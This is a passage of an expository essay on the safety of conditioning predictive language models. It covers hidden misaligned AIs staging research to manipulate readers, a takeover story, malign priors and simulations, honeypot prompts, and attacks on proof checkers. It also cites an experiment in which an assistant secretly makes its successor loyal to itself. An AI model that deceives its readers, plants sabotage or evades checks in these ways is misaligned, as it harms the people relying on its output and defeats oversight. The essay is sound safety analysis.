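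A prize committee has to decide whether an AI wrote a text, but a predictor can shift its probabilities a little with each clue. Saad and Ting found that papers whose authors declared using AI contained telltale words such as "delve" and "underscore" between 2.6 and 6.8 times as often as older papers. If such a word is four times as common in AI-assisted writing, one occurrence raises the odds of AI assistance about fourfold, and three independent occurrences raise them about 64-fold.

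Telltale words are becoming a weaker clue. Their excess in AI-assisted astronomy papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026, as authors learned which words gave them away. A predictor may find subtler patterns than a word list can, but if style becomes less informative, the quality of the work will count for more as evidence.

Style also matters once the model starts writing, because a few pages into an answer, most of the text it is conditioned on is its own. Given a prompt in a human mathematician's voice, the model might first predict a human author and gradually switch to an AI as the evidence builds up. The two answers about "The future of AI" fit this pattern, but they are too few to establish it.

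Hubinger and colleagues describe a complication that arises if the model recognises the text as its own. Whatever it writes next is then a correct prediction, because it is predicting its own output. Accuracy no longer favours one continuation over another, so it becomes very hard to guarantee anything about the output. They hope, as they do for models that recognise a prompt, that the model will learn to continue the text as though it came from the internet.

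### What kind of AI the predictor expects

Once the predictor has inferred that an AI wrote the text, it still has to predict how that AI behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this prediction depends on the discussion of AI in the model's training data. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other).

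The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two options. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

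| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added text about well-behaved AI made up only about 1% of the total, and it worked almost as well in situations it didn't cover. One would expect this if "You are an AI assistant" leads a predictor to draw on everything in its training data about how such assistants act.

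The evidence that existing writing about AI makes models worse is less clear. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so a score of 45% may reflect frequent guessing by a small model rather than a learned tendency to predict that AI behaves badly. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the score only to 51% and made no difference on the textbook questions. Still, removing the discussion of AI lowered both scores substantially, which random guessing alone wouldn't explain.

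The differences partly survived further training. After all four models received the same chatbot training, and with a prompt asking them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one. Even the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They trained each version only once, and picking one of two short answers is very different from doing research, so the results are weak evidence of how a much stronger predictor would continue a paper by an AI.

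### An AI author need not be dangerous

However, an AI author may be harmless. Most AI text on the web exists because someone wanted a product description or a tidier paragraph, and a predictor trained on it will predict more of the same. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", and the 2023 paper accepts that predicting an aligned AI would be fine.

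Openly published AI research can make an extraordinary page less suspicious. In the earlier example with proof of authenticity, a hidden AI that had arranged the page had a weight of 1 in 10,000, and people solving the alignment problem themselves had a weight of 1 in a million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a company's AI solves it openly. An honest AI author doesn't arrange or fake anything, so its work counts towards the condition's natural probability. The hidden AI's share of the outputs then falls from 99% to about 1%.

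However, the risk now depends on the company's AI. If 1 in 10 such systems would publish a misleading solution, about 11% of the outputs would come from an AI that misleads the reader, which is better than 99% but hardly safe. It is also doubtful that the good behaviour of today's assistants is much evidence of how an AI able to solve the problem would behave. Hubinger's 2025 essay distinguishes AI characters that a model borrows from fiction from those based on its best guess about how a real superintelligence would act. A weak model can't imitate the second kind well. Hubinger argues that as models get more capable, reinforcement learning will increasingly favour the second kind, both aligned and misaligned, and that the misaligned ones may be much better at hiding their misalignment. Asking for a historic breakthrough probably favours the second kind too, because an AI that acted like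 a clumsy fictional villain couldn't have made one.

Users could try to influence which kind of AI the predictor identifies as the author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on all the major laboratories having adopted some safer way of building AI, or on news reports that a particular technique works. If the predictor assigns the technique some chance of working, the reports make a well-behaved author more likely. If it assigns no chance, the reports are instead evidence of a mistake or manipulation. The user also needs a fairly good idea of what a safer method would be, and someone who has that might do better to build the safe AI directly. Hubinger and colleagues think the approach is more useful as a backstop, in case a condition meant to exclude AI authors fails.

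### What a reader can tell from the output

A reader can check a formal proof without knowing who wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked that Alpöge's code contained the right statement of the Riemann hypothesis, compiled, and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. These checks would have worked equally well whether the author was a person, a helpful AI or a hostile one.

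Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting that the author might be malign and allowing only proofs that a machine can check. They thought this was unlikely to be enough, because few useful outputs can be checked this way. Any checking system may also have weaknesses, especially if people also read the output.

For everything else, the text is poor evidence about its author. As with Alice's interview answers, a capable person and a misaligned AI that is pretending to cooperate could write the same research plan. Some word choices may suggest that a machine helped write the text, but they don't show what the machine was trying to do. Asking the model to name the author, as with the essay on the future of AI, only produces another line by the same predicted author, and an AI trying to pass for a person would sign with a person's name.

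## How could a predicted author manipulate the reader?

The greatest danger that Hubinger and colleagues see in the method is that a predictor with no aims of its own could write something that manipulates the person reading it. All it would have to do is accurately predict a manipulative author. The argument has four steps:

1. The user sets a condition that people are very unlikely to meet, such as a full solution to the alignment problem appearing within a year. This raises the odds that a misaligned AI is behind the page.
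2. Such an AI might expect people to query predictors about worlds like its own.
3. It would then publish text that serves its aims if somebody copies it out of a predictor and acts on it.
4. The predictor outputs its best guess at that text, because that is the likeliest continuation.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that the predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier. A myopic predictor wouldn't try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, but it could still write out a plan for doing so if it were predicting text by an AI that would try this.

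### A thousand years of staged research

Lucassen and Hubinger illustrate the argument with a story, which they admit is highly anthropomorphized. Some users want a thousand years of alignment research. They write fake press statements, news articles and papers about a world that suddenly agrees to work on alignment, and end the prompt with the title of a research overview. The model finds this history peculiar, because people hadn't seemed on track for it and the economic details don't quite make sense. It concludes that an AI may have been behind it.

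In the world the model then predicts, an AI has secretly taken over. The AI reasons that there may be other worlds where it doesn't exist, and that people there will predictably try to simulate a thousand years of alignment research. It therefore gets the humans in its world to produce a fake version of that research. Anyone who copies the results will be running code written by the AI instead of by human researchers, which will spread the AI's influence to their world.

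The post lists the assumptions behind this. The predictor is as capable as the task requires, stays accurate under any condition, and aims only to reduce its prediction error. It never considers that aliens might be simulating its whole world, and it assumes that nobody inside the predicted world reads the output of any copy of it. The assumptions about the AI are:

- There is some chance that a misaligned, manipulative AI already exists.
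- It knows that people run these models, and it wants to influence their world.
- It can foresee whatever condition they will choose, and can almost certainly bring it about.
- It can foresee which part of the output they will read, and can write that part to manipulate them extremely effectively.
- A single manipulated output is enough for the users to lose everything.

The argument depends on the assumptions about the AI, while most of those about the predictor only keep the problem simple. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that an AI in this position would expect people to query predictors, a 1/10 chance that it would care about influencing them, and a 1/10 chance that it would choose this kind of page. It would then produce the page in 1 case in 200. With the earlier prior of 1 in 10,000 for the AI, and a condition with a natural probability of 1 in a million, it would produce about a third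 of the outputs instead of 99%. If any one of the three probabilities were ten times lower, its share would be about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on guesses about the motives of a hypothetical AI.

### Must the training data contain such an AI?

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a good predictor should always give some probability to a malign superintelligence having written part of its data, or writing part of it in future, even if the training data contains nothing by one. They argue that conditioning on excellent alignment research raises this probability, so people should expect to see predictions of such AIs before any real ones exist.

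The probability rises only if the AI is more likely than people to produce the page, which is the assumption in question. A real network's training text must also give some indication of what such an AI would write. Novels and forum posts about AI risk can provide this. Lucassen and Hubinger's story, which explains the AI's motive and method, is itself on the public web. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most discussion of AI from the training text made a small model predict misaligned choices less often, so what people write about AI does seem to affect what models predict.

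If this part of the argument is right, a model predicting the future will mostly predict people when misaligned AIs are unlikely to arise, which makes the method fairly safe. But it will predict misaligned AIs instead if they are likely to arise. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that unless someone finds a way around this, the method does nothing to reduce the overall risk from AI, because it works only in worlds that were going to be safe anyway.

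### Can a weak model imitate a strong manipulator?

A predictor that is far from superintelligent can't reproduce a superintelligence's writing exactly, but Hubinger and colleagues think its best guess could still be quite dangerous. They compare the predictor to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. This researcher would be no cleverer than others, but trusting them would be very unwise, and hundreds of them could be an existential risk. The imitator only needs to understand that such AIs could exist and might try to do dangerous things.

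The comparison is a good reason not to trust the output, but it gives little reason to believe that reading the output is always fatal, which is Hubinger and colleagues' working assumption for most of their discussion. Laboratories, banks and journals deal with dishonest people of ordinary ability, and their checks catch many of them. A human impostor can also watch how colleagues react, change the story and follow a plan for years, while a predictor asked for one paper can't do any of this. It regains some of these advantages in a long conversation, where it can condition on the user's replies.

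A predictor may also fail to reproduce a clever trick accurately. A hidden flaw in a program can depend on a single line, and if the predictor gets that line slightly wrong, the program may be harmless or not run at all. When the chess network Allie had to play at grandmaster level without calculating ahead, it blundered in ways that strong players don't. A predictor would probably make similar mistakes when imitating a plot too complex for it.

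Sabotage can be much easier than good research. Someone who wants a safety plan to fail could leave out one important test, and a reader who doesn't know the test matters may not notice. A predictor that can write better-than-human research can probably also write better-than-human deception, so comparing the predicted author to an ordinary researcher understates the danger when the method works as users hope.

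### Why write for readers in another world?

An AI that has taken over its own world seems to have little reason to write for people somewhere else. Lucassen and Hubinger mention three possible motives but don't develop them. One is that the AI thinks it may be in a simulation, in which case its writing might be its only way to affect the world outside.

Another is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that if the universe is big enough to contain many similar agents, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. An AI that reasons this way might help distant agents because it expects that they are doing the same for it.

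The third is a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that the player would hand over the $100 on tails. Under some decision theories, the player should pay even after seeing tails, when paying gains them nothing. An AI that followed one of these theories might likewise do fake research for a thousand years for the sake of worlds where it never came to exist.

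Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound, and an AI that cares only about its own world would have no reason to act on it. But an AI might also publish a false solution to the alignment problem for a more ordinary reason, to get the people around it to build something that serves its aims. The predictor would reproduce that text just as faithfully, and the user could fall for a deception meant for somebody else. This deception would be less tailored to the user, but the AI would need no unusual decision theory or interest in predictors to attempt it.

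Lucassen and Hubinger also ask, but leave open, whether friendly AIs would try to reach the users in the same way, and whether this would help enough to be worth considering. If friendly AIs were as likely to exist as unfriendly ones and as interested in distant readers, inferring that an AI had staged the page would be much less alarming.

In a discussion under *Conditioning Generative Models*, participants disagreed about what a world would be like if it banned simulations, so that the predicted researchers couldn't use predictors of their own. One guessed that it would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers, and that it would look strange but its people could still solve alignment. Another thought it likelier that a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that someone would simulate it.

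The second participant based this worry on the Solomonoff prior, a mathematical ideal of prediction that favours short descriptions. The reply was that a language model's prior comes from its training data, so there is no reason to expect it to favour short descriptions over things that are likely in the world.

The AI explanation still has an advantage, because an AI would meet the condition on purpose and people would meet it only by chance. But the religious explanation starts out more probable, because religions have banned many things and no known AI has staged a civilisation. A predictor trained on historical records should therefore assign a higher probability to the AI explanation only if the condition is very improbable.

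### When the data might come from a simulation

Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the predictor does not treat its whole world as a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues treat the possibility that it does as a major problem in its own right, which they call *anthropic capture*. If a predictor gives a high probability to its data coming from a simulation, it has to predict what the people or AIs running the simulation will do next, and they could change anything at any moment. A malign AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor to influence its predictions.

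*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* gives an example. Humanity has a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether its president will approve, ten years later, of having gone to war. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such a decisive moment are easy to run, so they probably far outnumber the real one, and that civilisations able to run them are more likely to share the aliens' values than humanity's. Those civilisations would make the simulated president disappointed after a war and satisfied after a surrender. The oracle therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender, and humanity gives up territory.

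Whether a predictor could make this mistake depends on what it has learned to predict. Suppose its data comes from a weather camera on a roof in Oslo. If it has learned to predict that particular camera, simulated copies of the camera don't affect its predictions, even if a million of them will show the roof turning purple tomorrow. If it has instead learned to predict whatever source fits the pictures so far, the million copies are candidates too. Hubinger and colleagues want predictors of the first kind, which have a specific, physical understanding of where their data comes from.

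An unlikely condition can make the problem worse. A very lucky result from a random number generator, for instance, may be more likely in a simulation than in the real world. Adding further conditions can't rule out a simulation, because anything the user describes could also happen in one. This sets a second lower limit on how probable a condition must be to be safe, and Hubinger and colleagues see no way to reduce that limit by asking only about the past. They hope that a model won't represent the possibility of a simulation, since training doesn't require it. But a model that learns a very general method of searching for explanations would find this one too. They think people could be confident that the problem was solved only if they had tools for examining what the model has learned.

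### Can the agents inside a prior influence it?

The worry about simulations has a mathematical relative, which Paul Christiano set out in a 2016 blog post. The Solomonoff prior, also called the *universal prior*, considers every program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program a weight of

2^(−L)

where L is the program's length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight, but a program loses nothing by being slow.

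Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes how the inhabitants of a simulated universe could manipulate predictions. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent life might evolve there. Its inhabitants could discover that their physics is simple and realise that events in their universe affect the predictions of anyone using the Solomonoff prior. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our own universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control that program's predictions by moving iron. This program is too long to have much weight, but inhabitants of a simpler universe could look for places that shorter programs would read. They could use those places to give accurate predictions until somebody relied on the prior for an important decision,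 and then give whatever answer suited them.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The program might need 6 bytes for the rules, 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 bytes for an instruction for reading the output, for a total of 16. Xu estimates that describing the decision the inhabitants want to influence takes about a million bytes, so describing the universe adds very little to the total length. The guess for the starting pattern is the weakest, since nobody knows how large the pattern would have to be.

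Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because it needs no instruction to cheat. The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe decide to cheat.

A harder objection is that the inhabitants can't know how anyone reads their universe. In the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic imagines a universe whose output depends on 80 instructions with three options each. The inhabitants can't observe any of these instructions, so they face 3⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help them guess. Christiano replies that they can ignore the many possibilities they couldn't influence and try to influence a large number of the others at once, for example by building vast numbers of cameras or running extreme physics experiments.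 Most programs that simulate a universe don't read the user's camera either, so the inhabitants only have to do better than a program that does, which is itself very unlikely.

This reply seems right about the ideal prior, but the argument gets weaker as the predictor becomes more realistic. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so the inhabitants can't simulate anyone using it. They could simulate people using a practical substitute, but a practical method has to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates whole universes is extremely slow. A commenter answers that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress the officials without simulating the government.

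*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. The post lists many requirements: the other universe must be simple, develop intelligent life fairly quickly, have a great deal of computing power and contain inhabitants who care very much about influencing other universes. The hypothesis involving that universe also loses weight each time its inhabitants might have interfered but did not. The post with the oracle likewise concedes that the problem is unlikely to have practical consequences any time soon.

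The case is even weaker for language models. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't run a universe to choose the next word, and its training doesn't search through all programs in order of length. A very capable model might still consider simulations as one explanation among others, as some people do. But all of its training data came without interference from simulators, so it would have no reason to change its predictions unless it also predicted what they would alter and when.

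### Setting a trap for the author

If a user can't rule out a hostile author in advance, they could try to make it reveal itself. Jermyn suggested adding a *honeypot* to the prompt about Alice, the supposed alignment researcher. In one version, people have promised, at great sacrifice to themselves, to give control of all military hardware and factories to any AI that passes a certain test. A hostile Alice would be expected to claim the prize, unlike an aligned one. The user then asks the model for observations by other people in that world, to see whether she has taken over.

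An offer like that would make a clever AI suspicious, so Jermyn made it more believable. In the next version, only one country makes the promise, because it is desperate to destroy another. In the last version, the prompt refers only to some opportunity that would benefit an AI and harm people.

Jermyn recognised that all of these checks would catch only obvious attempts at manipulation. Alice could commit to steering humanity towards her goals over a million years, so gently that each change looked like people's own choice. Or she could wait for some rare event before acting. One reader added that even looking for subtle manipulation is dangerous, because the user has to read the manipulator's text to find it.

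### Proofs that a machine can check

Another safeguard is to accept only formal proofs, which a user can check without trusting the author. If the checker works correctly and the axioms are sound, any theorem it accepts is true.

Hubinger and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because few useful outputs can be checked and the checking may have weaknesses. The mathematics of 2026 shows that proof checkers can at least handle far more than small or routine results, including the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof.

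Nobody can read a proof that long, which helps protect against manipulation. A user could choose the theorem, run the checker on an isolated computer, keep only the verdict and delete the proof. A hostile author could still refuse to supply a proof, but it couldn't get a false theorem accepted or pass the user any advice. This addresses much of the concern about people reading the output, at least when the user needs only a verdict.

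The checking system still has to withstand an attack. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a model might predict that a malign AI would try to hack the computers it is running on. A Lean file could be used for this, because it can contain commands that the computer runs while processing it. Isolating the computer reduces this risk. Using several independently written checkers, as the University of Waterloo did for the Riemann proof, makes a bug in one of them less likely to let a false proof through.

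A greater difficulty is that a checker verifies only the exact statement it is given. The people who certified the Riemann proof also had to confirm that the code stated the right theorem. They could do so because mathematicians have agreed for well over a century on what the hypothesis means. There is no such agreement about what it means for an AI to do what people intend. An author who supplied both the definition and the proof could choose a definition that a dangerous system satisfies. For example, an AI proven never to send data over a network might still persuade its operators to do something harmful.

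A true theorem can also be harmful. A fast method for factoring large numbers would break widely used encryption, and a correct proof that the method works would make it more useful to an attacker.

People usually want to understand a result as well as know that it is true. Human experts have already worked through the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and alignment researchers would want to do the same with any theorem about safe AI. If they ask the model for an explanation, they are again reading text that no checker has approved. Most of a plan for making AI safe would also be unchecked, including what to build, what to test first and when to trust the result.

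## How unlikely a condition is safe to use?

Readers often can't tell from a text whether its author is trying to manipulate them, so users protect themselves mainly by choosing conditions that make a manipulative author unlikely. No condition removes the risk, but leaving the predictor unused is risky too. Somebody may build a dangerous AI before people solve the alignment problem, or people may act on a wrong solution of their own. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore compare each use of the predictor with the best alternative.

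Suppose a research plan has a chance c of solving the problem if people carry it out in reality. The user could instead condition on the plan having succeeded and read the solution. As before, n is the predictor's prior probability of a natural world, one without a hidden manipulative AI. The chance that the solution comes from people is nc / (nc + 1 − n), which is greater than c whenever

c < 2 − 1/n

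If n is 0.9, predicting the plan is better than carrying it out only if the plan has less than an 89% chance of working. If n is 0.5 or less, predicting is never better. The formula overstates how well predicting works, because it counts every output from a natural world as a success. It doesn't account for fiction, honest mistakes or the predictor's own errors.

A plan can work better as a prediction than in reality because a predicted plan only has to get the solution written down. If a model predicted a world where researchers survived a nuclear war and solved alignment, the user could read their solution even if the researchers had no means of using it. Plans whose benefits can't be written down don't have this advantage. Predicting a world with a good law on AI doesn't get the law passed in ours, and a predicted team of experienced researchers can help only through its papers, manuals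 and interviews.

### When a risk is worth taking

Lucassen and Hubinger advise never using a condition whose natural probability is below

odds of a hidden AI × odds that the best alternative succeeds

With the earlier prior of 1 in 10,000 for the AI, the limit is about 1 in 10,000 if the alternative has an even chance of success, the same as the probability floor. The limit rises to about 1 in 1,100 if the alternative has a 90% chance, and falls to about 1 in a million if it has a 1% chance. A condition of 1 in a million is still extremely dangerous, since only about 1% of its outputs would come from people, but it is no worse than an alternative that fails 99% of the time.

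Deadlines also affect how much risk is worth taking. In an example from Lucassen and Hubinger, people expect to solve alignment in 35 years, but they expect somebody to build a very powerful AI in 25. Each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. If the two are independent, people solve alignment first in about 8% of cases. If outputs from the predictor saved them ten years, that would rise to 50%, so the predictor would be worth using even if it had an 84% chance of ruining everything. If the solution were only 15 years away to begin with, saving ten years would raise the chance of finishing in time from 92% to 99.8%, and the predictor would be worth using only if its risk was below about 8%.

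This reasoning could justify nearly anything to someone pessimistic enough. It also relies on forecasts that nobody can make accurately, and a laboratory in a race has an obvious motive to decide that time is short.

### Conditions that delay dangerous AI

The simplest precaution is to ask only about the near future, which leaves little time for a misaligned AI to arise in the predicted world. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this works badly when the request is for a breakthrough. Humans are less likely to fully solve alignment within one year than within thirty, so a shorter forecast makes a hidden AI a more likely explanation for a solution. Near-term forecasts suit modest requests, such as next year's ordinary research.

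A user who needs more time could add an event that slows AI development to the condition. A fairly mild example is a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, so a ban might delay production by a few years while companies built new factories in the United States. Given the country's history of protectionist trade policy, a predictor might not assign the ban a very low probability. Hubinger and colleagues also mention a solar flare, a steep rise in the price of computing power, and a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. The user doesn't have to want any of these events to ask what would follow from them.

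Such a condition makes it less likely that a new AI will arise during the forecast, but more likely that a hidden one existed from the start. The table gives invented figures for a long forecast, with a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 that an AI able to arrange any condition already exists.

| Condition | Natural probability | Chance of an AI from the start | Chance that one arises later, if there was none | Total risk |
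|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% | 20% | 20% |
| Ban on exporting chip designs | 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 15% | 15% |
| Disaster that destroys most chip factories | 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Ban on AI research in every country | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

With these numbers, the disaster is the best choice. The worldwide ban almost eliminates new AIs but is so unlikely that it is worse than no condition. But if a hidden AI would arrange such a ban in only 1 case in 100, the 50% in the last row falls to about 1%, and the ban becomes the best condition in the table. The choice therefore depends on the same guess about the AI's motives as the rest of the argument.

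One longer plan from 2022 conditions first on a delay of a few years and then on a deeper change, such as the rise of a religion that sees dignity only in human work. The delay is meant to keep an AI from arising in time to stage the religious movement, so it has to come before the movement in the predicted history. The order in which the user adds the two conditions doesn't affect the final probabilities, and neither order rules out an AI that existed before the delay.

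Some changes to history sound unlikely but are fairly probable, because events could easily have gone the other way. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest using hindsight to find them. Suppose researchers chose one approach over another for trivial reasons, it failed, and they now know that the other would have worked. A world where they made the better choice is quite probable and useful to condition on. The condition still carries some risk, since researchers without hindsight may have been unlikely to have the insight behind the better choice.

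### Worlds with safer AI

Conditioning on the major laboratories having adopted a safer method, such as whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), is worthwhile only if the prediction adds something that people can't arrange in reality. Hubinger and colleagues suggest much closer cooperation between laboratories or far more thorough testing. These additions reduce the risk that honest laboratories make mistakes, but each one also makes the condition less likely to arise naturally, which makes it more likely that an AI staged the whole scene.

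The user could also ask the predictor which conditions to use. Hubinger and colleagues think this is a better starting point than asking for a solution to alignment, because people are more likely to make progress on conditioning predictors than to solve the whole problem. The predicted author of the answer would still have to be trustworthy. There may also be no safe condition, in which case a careful laboratory that had used its lead to look for one would have wasted that lead.

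### Self-fulfilling predictions and the random draw

A forecast can change what it forecasts. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, traders use a predictor to decide which shares to buy and sell. If it predicts that a share price will fall, they sell and the price falls. A prediction that the price would rise might also have come true. If the predictor takes its own influence into account, it may pick whichever forecast is most certain to come true, even if its only objective is the accuracy of that one forecast.

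Training on old text doesn't settle whether a predictor will do this, because its own outputs never affected that text. If a predictor doubles humanity's chance of success, a forecast of certain failure is self-consistent, since twice zero is zero, although one forum reader argued that only a forecast of success would be. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor might favor predictable worlds, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People would refuse to bring about a future that looked terrible, so the forecasts that come true would be those that look good to their readers, even if the futures they describe are bad.

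A possible remedy is to ask about a world where nobody reads the predictor's output. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, and the most likely reason they did might be that an AI had taken over. Hubinger and colleagues instead propose that people commit in advance to ignoring the output if a physical random number generator gives a certain result. The user then conditions on that result.

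Suppose the result of a draw has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If a hidden AI can't influence the draw, the result is equally likely with or without one, so conditioning on it doesn't change the odds that one exists. This is better than choosing at random among helpful weather patterns, because an AI that controls the weather could still arrange one of them.

The user can condition only on a report of a random draw, and an AI could fake the report or tamper with the generator. If an AI would do so in 1 case in 10, the report has a probability of about 0.101 with an AI present and 0.001 without one. Seeing the report therefore multiplies the odds that an AI is present by about 101, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1%.

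Lucassen and Hubinger ask, but don't answer, whether the same trick could make other conditions safer to use. Researchers might commit to giving up predictors and following some excellent plan if a billion-sided die shows a 1, and then condition on the 1. The researchers would need extraordinary trust in the die, because even if a hidden AI had only a one-in-a-million chance of faking the roll, conditioning on the 1 would raise the odds that such an AI exists about a thousandfold.

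A fair draw also doesn't account for other predictors. If another system forecasts what the first predictor would have said, and people read that forecast, the first predictor's output still affects the world it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the user has to condition on there being no powerful AI at all, which is stricter than excluding only malign AI. They are pessimistic about relying on people to ignore the output.

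### Splitting the work between runs

Instead of asking for one extraordinary document, a user can ask for parts of it in separate *runs*, each with its own condition. Lucassen and Hubinger work out when this helps for a plan with two independent steps, whose chances of success are x₁ and x₂. If a single run predicts both steps, the chance of a natural output is

nx₁x₂ / (nx₁x₂ + 1 − n)

If each step has its own run, both outputs have to be natural, so the chance is

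nx₁ / (nx₁ + 1 − n) × nx₂ / (nx₂ + 1 − n)

In their example, one step has a chance of 0.9 and the other has a chance of 0.1. The table uses n = 0.9 and adds a second plan where each step has a chance of 0.01.

| How the user gets the two results | Steps of 0.9 and 0.1 | Two steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both in one run | 45% | 0.09% |
| Predict each in its own run | 42% | 0.7% |
| Carry out the easier step, predict the harder one | 43% | 0.08% |
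| Carry out both in reality | 9% | 0.01% |

For the first plan, one run is slightly better than two, because the easy step hardly needs a prediction and running it separately adds another chance of predicting a manipulative author. For the second plan, two runs are more than seven times as good as one. A single run would condition on an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which strongly suggests an AI, while each separate run conditions only on an event with a probability of 1 in 100.

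Rearranging the two formulas shows that separate runs win whenever

x₁ + x₂ < 2 − 1/n

With n = 0.9, the two chances must add up to less than 0.89. The steps needn't be very unlikely, since two steps with a 0.4 chance each qualify. Surprisingly, predicting both steps together always beats carrying out one and predicting the other, but this result assumes that a natural output always solves the problem. A user who has already completed the easier step and checked the result has no reason to predict it.

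### When many runs fail together

The risk of getting a manipulated output grows with the number of runs. If each run has an independent probability p of simulating a manipulative author, we should expect one manipulated output in about 1/p runs. With p at 1%, a hundred runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. For someone who thinks a single manipulated output is fatal, a risk that looks small for one run quickly becomes unacceptable for a research programme.

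The runs may not be independent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the predictor may have much better information than its users about whether dangerous AIs are likely. Suppose users think there is a 1% chance that the predictor attributes its outputs to such an AI, but the predictor assigns this a probability of either 0% or 100%. Then the outputs are all good or all bad, and the risk from a hundred runs is still 1%. Correlation can also change which plan is best. If the two runs in the first plan failed together as often as possible, the chance of two good outputs would equal the riskier run's chance of a good output, about 47%, which is better than the 45% from a single run.

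A hidden AI could weaken this protection. Lucassen and Hubinger note that it might keep signs of its existence off the internet, so that the predictor stays uncertain. The AI's average probability wouldn't change, but it would turn up in some runs and not others, so more runs would mean more danger.

Users might also take a majority vote across several runs. If three independent runs each have a 10% chance of being bad, at least two are bad only 2.8% of the time. This works for questions with short answers, but three research plans may all differ and still be good. Hubinger and colleagues add that voting helps only if a single bad output is survivable, which wouldn't be the case if that output hacked the computer before anyone counted the votes.

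### Why the runs can't simply be chained

Parallel runs suit problems that need many people working side by side. For problems that need one long line of thought, it seems natural to predict a year of research, put the results into the next prompt as though they existed today, and ask for another year.

Each import of predicted research into the prompt makes the condition less likely. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a year's worth of research appearing overnight is much stranger than the same research appearing after a year. Suppose each import multiplies the natural probability by 1/100, and a hidden AI with a prior of 1 in 10,000 would produce all the imported work. The AI's share of the outputs is then about 1% after one import, 50% after two and 99% after three. Methods that break a question into smaller ones and pass the answers between copies of a model have the same problem.

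A more innocent explanation for work that appears overnight is that a predictor wrote it. This explanation is correct, so a good predictor should eventually infer it, and the odds of a hidden AI then stop rising. Hubinger and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the predictor may expect the one that wrote the work to be misaligned.

In a 2022 forum discussion, one reader suggested a version in which the date hardly advances. A predicted researcher wakes up on the same day repeatedly, with no memory of the earlier days but with notes on all the work so far. Misaligned AIs from later years can't interfere, because the predictor never has to forecast those years. The real researcher could also answer an occasional question to check that the predictions were still accurate. But the predictor must still account for the growing pile of notes, so the proposal works only if it treats the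 notes as a product of the procedure itself and treats that procedure as trustworthy.

### Asking for less

Asking for more than the predictor can produce adds risk without improving the output. If a model cannot yet solve the alignment problem, conditioning it on "a full solution" makes it more likely to predict an AI author, and the user still gets no solution. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest ordering conditions from most to least likely, measuring the output quality for each, and stopping when the quality no longer improves.

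With the usual prior of 1 in 10,000 for the AI, such a list might look like this:

| Natural probability of the condition | AI's share of the outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

If a 1-in-100 condition gives no better output than a 1-in-10 condition, the user can go back to 1 in 10 without trying 1 in 1,000. Finding this out takes one run with a 1% risk.

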